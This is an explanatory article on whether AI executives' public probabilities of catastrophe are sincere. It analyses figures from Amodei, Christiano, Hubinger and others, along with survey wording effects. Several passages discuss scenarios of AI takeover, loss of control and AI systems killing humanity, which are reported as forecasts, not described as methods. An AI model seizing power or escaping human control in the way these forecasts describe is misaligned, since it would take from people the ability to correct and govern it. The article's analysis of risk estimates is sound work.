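# AI executives' stated probabilities of catastrophe as a test of sincerity

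## What p(doom) is and what a sincere figure would be

P(doom) is the probability a person gives that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. Speakers often don't specify the event or the deadline. Some executives of AI companies (chief executives, founders, chief scientists and board members) have given figures in public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 25% and Elon Musk as much as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Other executives decline to give a number. All of them are building and raising money for the technology they describe, so listeners disagree about whether they mean what they say.

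### The week of 8 September 2026

That disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that, if anything, many executives soften their phrasing in the press to sound sensible and voice their fear in private.

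Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger leads Anthropic's research into alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported a follow-up post in which he rated the risk from present models as low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal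 software blog, Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Axios observed that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. The timing fed the suspicion of marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are implying that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment.

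There is also a fair amount of evidence that the warnings are sincere. Companies rarely advertise by having the person in charge of a safety problem announce that nobody has a plan for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Hubinger spoke on the record and unprompted, about work he was responsible for. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is decent evidence that Coxon believes his own warning. It is much weaker evidence for his report of what executives say in private, because he could be honest and still have misjudged a few conversations.

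Investors' reactions don't show whether the warnings are sincere, since a marketing stunt can fail and a sincere warning can be good for business. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that AI shares fell during the week of warnings. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) reported that in November investors nonetheless bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares under a prospectus containing that warning. The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, rejected the choice between alarm and advertising, arguing that the warnings help sell the technology, "intentional or not". If Serazio is right, listeners can learn very little about whether a speaker believes a statement from the fact that the company profits from it.

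### A probability for something that happens once

The term "p(doom)" began as shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum where people interested in careful reasoning were discussing the dangers of AI years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The "p" is the standard notation for a probability. The earliest known use seems to be a 2009 comment on the forum by the programmer Tim Tyler. The term stayed jargon until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of catastrophe, and newspapers began using the term.

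Probability of this kind is subjective: it measures how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that her boiler will fail this winter. She means that she expects a breakdown about as much as she would expect to draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. She is not reporting how often it happens, since there is only one boiler and one such winter. She would consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the boiler fails. The probability she would act on in this way is her credence, even if she tells other people a different number. Her husband may know the same facts and put the chance at 20% without either of them having made an arithmetic error. A breakdown in January would not prove her wrong, since she gave it a 10% chance of happening.

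Nobody has a failure record for superintelligence like the one available for a model of boiler, so estimates of p(doom) vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, contrasts the 99.99% estimate of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy with the view of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

In a comparison that circulated widely that week, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An engineer could base much of that figure on test results and the record of earlier aircraft, whereas Hubinger's rests on judgment, so an outsider has less reason to trust his. The difference matters less for the speaker, because someone who truly believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die has as much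 reason to act on it as if the figure had come from flight data. People who doubt the number therefore look for signs that the speaker is acting on it.

### Sincere, accurate, calibrated, consistent

Much of the argument in September ran together four properties that a stated figure can have.

| Property | What has to agree | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | The stated probability and the speaker's credence | The credence, which only the speaker can observe |
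| Accuracy | The stated probability and what then happens | The outcome |
| Calibration | A speaker's stated probabilities and how often such events happen | The outcomes of many forecasts |
| Consistency | The speaker's figures with one another | At least two figures that bear on the same question |

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens. If the boiler fails, a forecast of 90% was off by 10 percentage points and a forecast of 10% was off by 90. Calibration is measured over a forecaster's whole record. If an engineer is well calibrated, about one in ten of the boilers given a 10% chance of failing will fail. Consistency applies to repeated answers to the same question and to answers to related questions. A person who puts extinction by 2036 at 10% cannot consistently put extinction by 2030 at 15%, because extinction by 2030 is also extinction by 2036.

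Four heating engineers show how far these come apart. Assume that one boiler in ten fails each winter.

- An anxious engineer says what she thinks every time. On Monday she gives a boiler a 90% chance of failing, and on Tuesday, with no new information and after a better night's sleep, 40%. The boiler runs until spring, as do most of those she frets about. She is sincere and nothing else.
- A salesman privately thinks a boiler sound but tells its owner that it has a 95% chance of failing, because he wants to sell a new one. To the owner's insurer he says 5%. The boiler fails. What he told the owner was accurate by luck; it was also insincere, at odds with his other answer, and typical of a record in which most such warnings come to nothing.
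- A third engineer quotes 10% to every customer, and over the years a tenth of those boilers do fail, so his record is perfectly calibrated. He quotes the same 10% for one that he has just found cracked, and over supper he tells his wife that it is 80% likely to go. It goes. On that boiler he was insincere, inconsistent and a long way off.
- The last has told every customer "30%" for twenty years because the line sells service contracts. He has never contradicted himself. He does not believe the figure, events do not bear it out, and when a boiler does fail he has missed by 70 points.

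The last engineer shows a problem with testing executives' sincerity by comparing their interviews. An executive who gives the same figure each time may consistently believe it or may be repeating a rehearsed line.

The September criticisms challenge different properties of the executives' claims, and separating them resolves some of the dispute. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who was as hostile to Anthropic as anyone, guessed in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that an ideology of technological salvation drives the companies' leaders and many of their staff. He disputed the claim itself because he does not think agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He was charging them with inaccuracy, which more or less presupposes that they are sincere. Anthony Ha, an editor at TechCrunch, objected that "over 10%" had no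 checkable calculation behind it, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch discussion. He is right, but a person can report a hunch sincerely. Seymour's sales-pitch argument comes closer to an attack on sincerity, and showing that the risk is small would not support it.

### Why a stated figure changes

If an executive says 10% one year and 25% the next, the obvious explanation is that their belief changed. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they see new evidence, and several people said in September that new evidence had changed their views. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Hubinger said that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.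 To an outsider, such a change looks honest if the speaker can name the evidence for it.

A stated probability can also change because the question changed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, recalled a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the project AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question named humanity's loss of control over advanced AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. The second question is narrower, so no one could coherently give it the higher probability, though two different groups of respondents might. Wording alone seems able to double a number. Retelling can also distort a figure. Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", roughly 2030, and Hubinger of "the next decade", which runs to 2036.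 paddo merged the two and had Hubinger giving over 10% for "this decade", which makes Hubinger seem much more alarmed than the original does.

A stated figure can also change with the speaker's incentives. People usually suspect executives of exaggerating the danger to investors. Coxon's claim, if true, suggests that executives play it down to journalists. The same person could do both in one month, since investors, senators and job candidates each reward a different answer. A listener who wants to correct a publicly stated figure for the speaker's incentives therefore does not know whether to raise or lower it.

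A stated probability may vary simply because it was never precise. Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted by Scribner). Axios suggested that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone whose honest view is "somewhere between a tenth and a third" may say 10% in one interview and 25% in another without having changed their mind or misled anyone. Hubinger's figure is only a lower limit, so if he said 30% next year, the two statements would be compatible even if his credence had not changed.

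### What a number adds to tone

Before September, most public judgments of sincerity rested on whether an executive sounded grave or glib, and it is hard to hold anyone to a tone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that with its newest models the company was "sailing in unknown waters", which is compatible with a credence of 1% or 50%. Hubinger's figure of ">10% within the next decade" excludes any lower credence. If he told a group of investors in the same month that the chance was 1%, at least one of the two figures would not be his credence, and anyone could see that without interpreting his manner. A number also constrains the answers to related questions, such as the risk by 2030 or the risk if nobody builds superintelligence, so an interviewer can ask those questions and see whether the answers fit.

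A listener can learn much less about a speaker's sincerity from a single number. Its value as evidence depends on how much more likely a sincere person is to say it than an insincere one. Suppose a listener thinks someone in Hubinger's position is equally likely to speak from conviction or to promote the company. If one in five convinced people would write such a post, and one in five promoters would too, reading it leaves the listener at fifty-fifty. If only one in twenty promoters would write it, the odds become four to one in favour of conviction. Hubinger's 10% seems unlikely to shift the odds that way, because a promoter could just as easily write the same figure. A promoter would have been tempted to leave out the admission that Anthropic has no plan, so that admission is better evidence of conviction.

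## What event, deadline and conditions a figure refers to

An executive who gives two different figures contradicts himself only if both refer to the same event, deadline and conditions, and usually they don't. Dario Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a ruinous war. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, put his p(doom) at 50% "given an undefined time period". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 that the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", so his estimate applies only if somebody builds human-level AI. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collected Mostaque's and Legg's remarks in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

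Lists of p(doom) figures encourage readers to rank people whose answers have little in common. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that places executives' figures on the same scale as Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack, though it warns that definitions differ and that speakers often leave out the time horizon.

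### The parts of an operationalized forecast

A listener can hold a speaker to a figure once the speaker has specified the event, the deadline, the conditions and a rule for deciding whether the event occurred. Forecasters call such a forecast operationalized.

| Part | Loose version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Doom" | AI systems hold power that no government can take back |
| Deadline | "Soon" | By 31 December 2036 |
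| Conditions | Left unsaid | Somebody builds superintelligence by that date |
| Rule for deciding | None | A named panel rules in January 2037, using criteria it published in advance |

Extinction is the narrowest event that people commonly call doom. AI systems could also take control of the world and leave most people alive. A war or an engineered disease that AI helped cause could wreck civilisation without any AI system taking control. Someone who counts all of these as doom should give a higher figure than someone who counts only extinction, even if they agree about how likely each event is.

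Conditions cause more trouble, because speakers often don't notice that they are assuming one. A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. Someone who says "30% if somebody builds superintelligence" may still put the overall probability low if they doubt that anybody will build it. People also make different assumptions about countermeasures, so two speakers with the same views may give different figures. One may say 50% as a warning, meaning "if the companies carry on like this", while the other says 10% because they expect governments to step in.

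The rule for deciding whether the event has happened matters when people could disagree about the outcome. Suppose that in 2036 AI agents run most of a country's ministries and officials could, in theory, switch them off. Some people would call that a takeover and others good administration. Extinction is much clearer, but nobody would be left to record it or to credit a forecaster for predicting it. A written rule would still tell listeners what the speaker meant.

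Two honest figures for the same question can also differ because the speaker has adjusted one for other people's opinions. Hinton usually puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, but *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying in a 2024 question-and-answer session that he actually thinks the risk is "more than 50%". The higher figure is his own reading of the evidence, which forecasters call an independent impression. The lower one is his all-things-considered view, which gives weight to well-informed colleagues who worry less. A listener who heard the two figures in separate interviews might suspect Hinton of tailoring his answer to each audience.

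The adjusted figure is the speaker's credence, so for most purposes it is the one to compare with their conduct. But the adjustment gives executives some freedom to lower the figure, because they can always find less worried colleagues and they alone decide how much weight those colleagues' views deserve.

### One set of beliefs, three honest answers

Imagine a chief executive who pictures a hundred equally likely ways the next ten years could go. In 33 of them, somebody builds superintelligence by the end of 2036. In 10 of those 33, humans permanently lose control to it, and in 3 of those 10, it has killed everyone by the same date. She thinks neither disaster can happen without superintelligence. Three people ask her about the risk.

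- A podcaster asks for the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036. She says 3%.
- A senator asks for the chance that humans permanently lose control to AI by then. She says 10%.
- A safety researcher asks for the chance of losing control by then if somebody builds superintelligence. That is 10 futures out of 33, so she says 30%.

Multiplying a 33% chance of superintelligence by a 30% chance of losing control of it gives about a 10% chance of losing control. If there is then a 30% chance that everyone dies, the overall chance of that outcome is about 3%.

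Assumptions about countermeasures widen the range. Suppose that in 11 of the 33 futures with superintelligence, the companies raced to build it, and humans lose control in 6 of them. In the other 22, the companies slowed down and took precautions, and humans lose control in 4. Her figure is then 55% (6 in 11) if the companies race and 18% (4 in 22) if they slow down and take precautions.

An executive who chose the event, deadline and conditions for each figure could tell investors that the probability of catastrophe is 3% and tell senators in the same week that it is 55%. Both figures would pass a test of sincerity if she believed them, but each audience would come away with a poor idea of what she thinks.

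### Paul Christiano's figures, 2023 to 2026

Paul Christiano has given different probabilities for different versions of the question. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2023 he published a short post, *My views on "doom"*, because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome and he had several answers.

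He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7 for a takeover by later systems that those AIs build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that can make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9. He gave a 46% chance to his broadest category, that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. That figure combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without a takeover, and 15 for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

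Six days later *The Independent* ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Christiano had himself spoken of a 50-50 chance of doom on a podcast, and the number fits his broadest category. But a reader who took "doom" to mean mass death would have thought he put its probability at more than twice his actual figure.

Christiano also told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

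His next figures were more specific. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September that rapid acceleration in AI capabilities might lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". In a footnote he put the all-things-considered risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years if the world gets through the first, so he expected the danger to grow somewhat.

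In November, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of the first, in which he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" and called this his most important sentence. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and a person who tried to stop them would do about as well as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even then.

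A few days later the podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano for the risk over the next 6 to 12 months. He answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

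| When | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | None | None stated | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | 46% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
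| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| November 2026, lecture | AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026, podcast | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026, podcast | AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed | Significantly more than 10% |

September's 4% and the podcast's 10% are the most comparable figures. Both are overall figures for one year, and "loss of control" and "takeover" are nearly the same event. If Christiano meant the 10% literally, his estimate more than doubled in ten weeks. According to Constantin, he gave a reason for such an increase, pointing to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

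"More like 10% than 1%" is an imprecise answer, though. If risks are compared by ratio, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, since 3 is roughly three times 1 and 10 is roughly three times 3. September's 4% was then already more like 10% than 1%. His remark that full speed would mean significantly more than 10% suggests that he had something near 10% in mind for the overall risk, so his estimate probably did rise, but it is unclear by how much.

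September's 15% and the lecture's coin flip cover the same three years, but they are not comparable. The 15% is his overall risk, while the coin flip applies only if the companies go at full speed. He could hold both views at once, but if full speed carries a 50% risk and the overall risk is 15%, full speed can have at most a 30% chance of happening, even if every slower path is perfectly safe. In the lecture he called the risk on slower paths exceptionally high, which would lower that limit. So either he thought in September that the companies were unlikely to go at full speed, or his overall figure had risen by the time of the lecture.

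The 22% estimate from 2023 is not tied to a calendar date. A 15% chance of takeover before September 2029 is consistent with an unchanged overall estimate of 22%, if he had come to expect powerful AI soon, but also with one that had risen to 60%. By September 2026, he had certainly changed his view of how soon a takeover might happen.

His most quoted line, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, contained no number. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) both led with it. To be the most likely cause, an AI accident only has to be more likely than each other cause. Heart disease kills about one American in five, so a risk somewhat above 20% might be enough, which is close to the figure he had published in 2023. Wells's subtitle, "AI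 will probably kill most of us", requires a probability above 50%.

### Deadlines and conditions in the retelling

Some reporters made similar mistakes with the deadline in Evan Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade", though Fox Business kept it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the sentence correctly but restated it a few lines later as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the text. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, changed the deadline to 2030 and credited the number to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

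The deadline is easy to get wrong because Hubinger was replying to Coxon's warning about "the end of the decade". If the danger were spread evenly over the ten years to September 2036, moving the deadline to the end of 2030 while keeping the 10% figure would more than double the claimed risk. A 10% chance over the ten years would include only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% by September 2036.

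Reports of a forecast also add or drop conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept Hubinger's ten-year deadline but added "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's sentence. The added phrase turns an unconditional forecast into one that applies only if people are careless.

Reports of Christiano's estimates were less accurate. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, changed the deadline for Christiano's roughly 50% estimate from three years to "the next year or so". Wilkins also attributed to him a "maybe 20 percent" chance of people being dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year. Dellinger, whose article Wilkins cited, had attributed that estimate to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. Mowshowitz (2026),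 in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition but omitted the deadline. EconoTimes, a much smaller outlet, included both in its headline, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

Anyone who wants to show that an executive has contradicted an earlier estimate has to start from the recording or the speaker's own text. Judging by Wilkins's article alone, Christiano's one-year estimate of the probability of a takeover would seem to have jumped from 4% to about 50% in two months.

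### How wording moves the answers

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers in ways that logic doesn't justify. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had all published at six leading AI venues. Each received a randomly assigned version of the question about extinction.

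| What the researchers had to estimate | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 19.4% | 10% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

The median is the middle answer. The means are much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large figures.

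The median probability doubled when Grace and colleagues named loss of control as the cause, even though this made the event narrower. The 2022 survey had found the same doubling with far fewer respondents, and the repeat result, with hundreds of people answering each version, makes chance a much less likely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause helps people picture the disaster, which makes it seem more likely. Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and did not change the median, which suggests that most people who saw no deadline were already thinking about the next century or so.

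The same respondents were even less consistent about when machines would overtake them. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the gap of nearly seventy years came from the phrasing.

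The answer format can matter even more. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was about 5% among people who answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million among people who first saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in so many". This gap suggests that few respondents had a settled estimate before they were asked.

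Figures also depend on who answers. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the median of the AI researchers who answered the 100-year version in 2023, but people who choose to work on a danger presumably tend to take it most seriously.

The wording of a question should influence an executive who has thought about the subject for years less than it influences a typical survey respondent. Still, if an interviewer asks about "AI going wrong" one year and "losing control of AI" the next, a rise from 5% to 10% is weak evidence that the executive's belief changed, and even weaker evidence of dishonesty. The change in wording would need to have a much larger effect to explain a rise from 5% to 50%.

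### Objections to p(doom) as a measure

Some critics want people to stop quoting p(doom) figures. Isaac King made the simplest case in a 2024 LessWrong post, *Stop talking about p(doom)*. He argued that people who trade figures have different events, deadlines and conditions in mind, so they may think they disagree when they don't, or miss a real disagreement. He wanted them to name the event they meant.

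One reply to King is that even a vague figure rules something out. The imaginary chief executive's answers ranged from 3% to 55%, a factor of about eighteen, but no choice of definitions can explain the gap between Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% and Yann LeCun's opinion that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. King is right, however, about comparing one executive's statements over time, because those figures often differ by a factor of two or three, which a change of definition could easily produce. His remedy requires one extra sentence from the interviewer.

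Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that forecasters have no reliable way to justify a probability of extinction by AI. There are no past cases to count, as an insurer counts car crashes, and no theory that yields a number, as the laws of motion do for an asteroid's path. Forecasters are left with their own judgment. People normally earn trust in their judgment through a record of successful forecasts, but nobody can build such a record on an event that happens at most once. They concluded that governments should not use these numbers to justify burdensome restrictions on people who don't share the forecaster's hunch.

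Shendruk quoted them in September and called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, added that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10%, the public takes it as an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event.

The objection is a reasonable one about policy, but it also applies to inaction. A government that does nothing is relying on a judgment that the risk is small, and nobody has a track record for that judgment either. The objection is much weaker against using the figures to test sincerity, because the listener wants to know the speaker's hunch, and Christiano offered his September numbers as no more than that. It does limit how precise the test can be. If a sincere person's answer can vary between 33% and 66% from one day to the next, as Christiano said in 2023 that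 his might, then we can't judge someone's honesty from a modest change in their figure.

Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is very likely, but they object to expressing the risk as a single probability. In a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they called doing so "defeatist". Someone may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. If most experts mean that the world won't act and the public hears that it can't, people may give up on preventing a disaster they could have stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. They also complained that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers like baseball cards, when in their view even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting the field down.

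A speaker can answer the main objection by giving both an overall figure and conditional ones. Christiano partly did this in November, when he distinguished full-speed development from slower development. The overall figure is still useful because it includes the speaker's guess about what people will actually do.

An estimate of the risk if AI companies slowed down is especially interesting when it comes from an executive, because her own company would be among those that had to slow down. If a chief executive puts the risk at 25% overall but at 5% with a joint slowdown by the leading companies, she implies that most of the danger comes from the pace her company helps set. An interviewer can then ask what she has done to change that pace.

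## Executives who give a number

Checking whether an executive's estimate has changed requires the date, setting, question and exact wording of each answer. Reporters tend to keep the percentage and paraphrase the rest. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each discussed the probability of catastrophe repeatedly over several years. A few other founders and research leaders are known for a single figure.

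### Dario Amodei, 2023 to 2026

Amodei's best-known estimate comes from an interview with the software investor Logan Bartlett, released on 6 October 2023 as The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023). Amodei put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and said he had often given that range. It combined the risks that AI systems go wrong by themselves, that people or governments misuse them, that AI sets off conflicts, and that societies fail to cope. He put the chance that the technology arrives and "everything goes fine" at 75% to 90%.

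Extinction is therefore only one of the outcomes he was counting. Bartlett's chapter list also separates the two subjects. "Will AI destroy humanity?" starts about an hour into the conversation and lasts 35 seconds, and "Probability of AI Catastrophe" begins nearly forty minutes later.

Amodei gave a single number when Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, asked for his p(doom) at an Axios conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he said he really hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* explained the bad outcomes as ones large enough to threaten whole societies, including existential risks, misuse and runaway AI. This explanation is TechRadar's, though it is close to Amodei's own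 list from 2023.

In both interviews Amodei's good and bad outcomes add up to 100%, which leaves no room for anything in between. Suppose AI cures several diseases, puts tens of millions of people out of work and makes a few governments more repressive. Most people wouldn't say that things had gone really, really well, or that civilisation had suffered a catastrophe. If Amodei counts such a future as bad, his 25% covers much milder events than his listeners probably imagine. If he leaves it out, his two figures can't both be exact. An interviewer could have cleared this up by asking how likely he thought a mediocre outcome was.

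He wrote about the dangers at much greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay from January 2026. It sorts them into AI systems that act against human wishes, the use of AI for mass destruction or to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. These categories match the dangers he added together in 2023 fairly well, so his view of what could go wrong seems to have changed little. His wording about likelihood is looser. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of "real danger" that superhuman AI will do civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and wisely. Someone could honestly use "real danger" to describe a 5% risk or a 40% one. On regulation, Amodei saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be justified, but only on stronger evidence of imminent danger than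 existed at the time.

The 10% to 25% range came up again in June 2026 in *Inside Anthropic*, a Bloomberg documentary. The interviewer, Emily Chang, told Amodei that he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly that level, and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. He said he certainly hoped not, and explained "that probability" by saying that the technology exists, many countries and companies can build it, and new companies will appear if the existing ones hold back. Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei agreed that "25% is too high" and said Anthropic was trying to make the probability much lower.

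He meant that a 25% risk was too high to accept. Someone who read that sentence alone could think he had revised his estimate to below 25%.

Letting an interviewer's number stand is weaker evidence of a belief than volunteering one. Amodei may have agreed with the range, or he may have wanted to move on to his point about competition. "Civilizational collapse" was also Chang's phrase, and it is narrower than the event Amodei described in 2023. For example, a dictatorship that used AI to rule the world permanently would be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, even if civilisation didn't collapse.

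Early in the longer version of the same conversation, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said the danger was "getting to be a bigger and bigger risk". Later he said he thought humanity would get through and that he was "increasingly optimistic". The remarks are consistent if he thinks AI is becoming more dangerous but people are getting better at handling it. He would have to give a new probability to show which change he thinks is larger.

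By late summer Amodei sounded more urgent. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that on 15 August he published a long post on X rejecting the idea that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom about AI. Four weeks later, five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, CBS interviewed him. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying "We need to slow down", and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported that he considered the pace of development a warning sign. CBS titled one clip with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. That gives him a reason to have raised his estimate, but neither CBS headline included a percentage.

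| Date | Setting | Event | Figure | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Podcast hosted by an investor | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | Amodei |
| September 2025 | Axios conference in Washington | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Amodei |
| January 2026 | His own essay | Civilisation-level damage | "Real danger" | Words only |
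| June 2026 | Bloomberg documentary | "Civilizational collapse" | 10–25% | Chang |
| September 2026 | CBS interview | Risks for humanity | "We need to slow down" | Words only |

None of the three percentages has a deadline.

It is hard to tell whether Amodei's estimate rose between 2023 and 2025, because the later figure is at the top of the earlier range. If his best guess in 2023 was the middle of the range, about 17%, then 25% was an increase of nearly half. But the range may have described how much his answer varied from day to day, and he may have been more pessimistic than usual on the day VandeHei asked. Amodei's comments on another of his forecasts suggest that he doesn't mean such numbers very precisely. When Chang asked whether he still thought AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he said he had only meant to convey an order of magnitude. If he thinks of p(doom) in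 the same way, he may see little difference between 10% and 25%.

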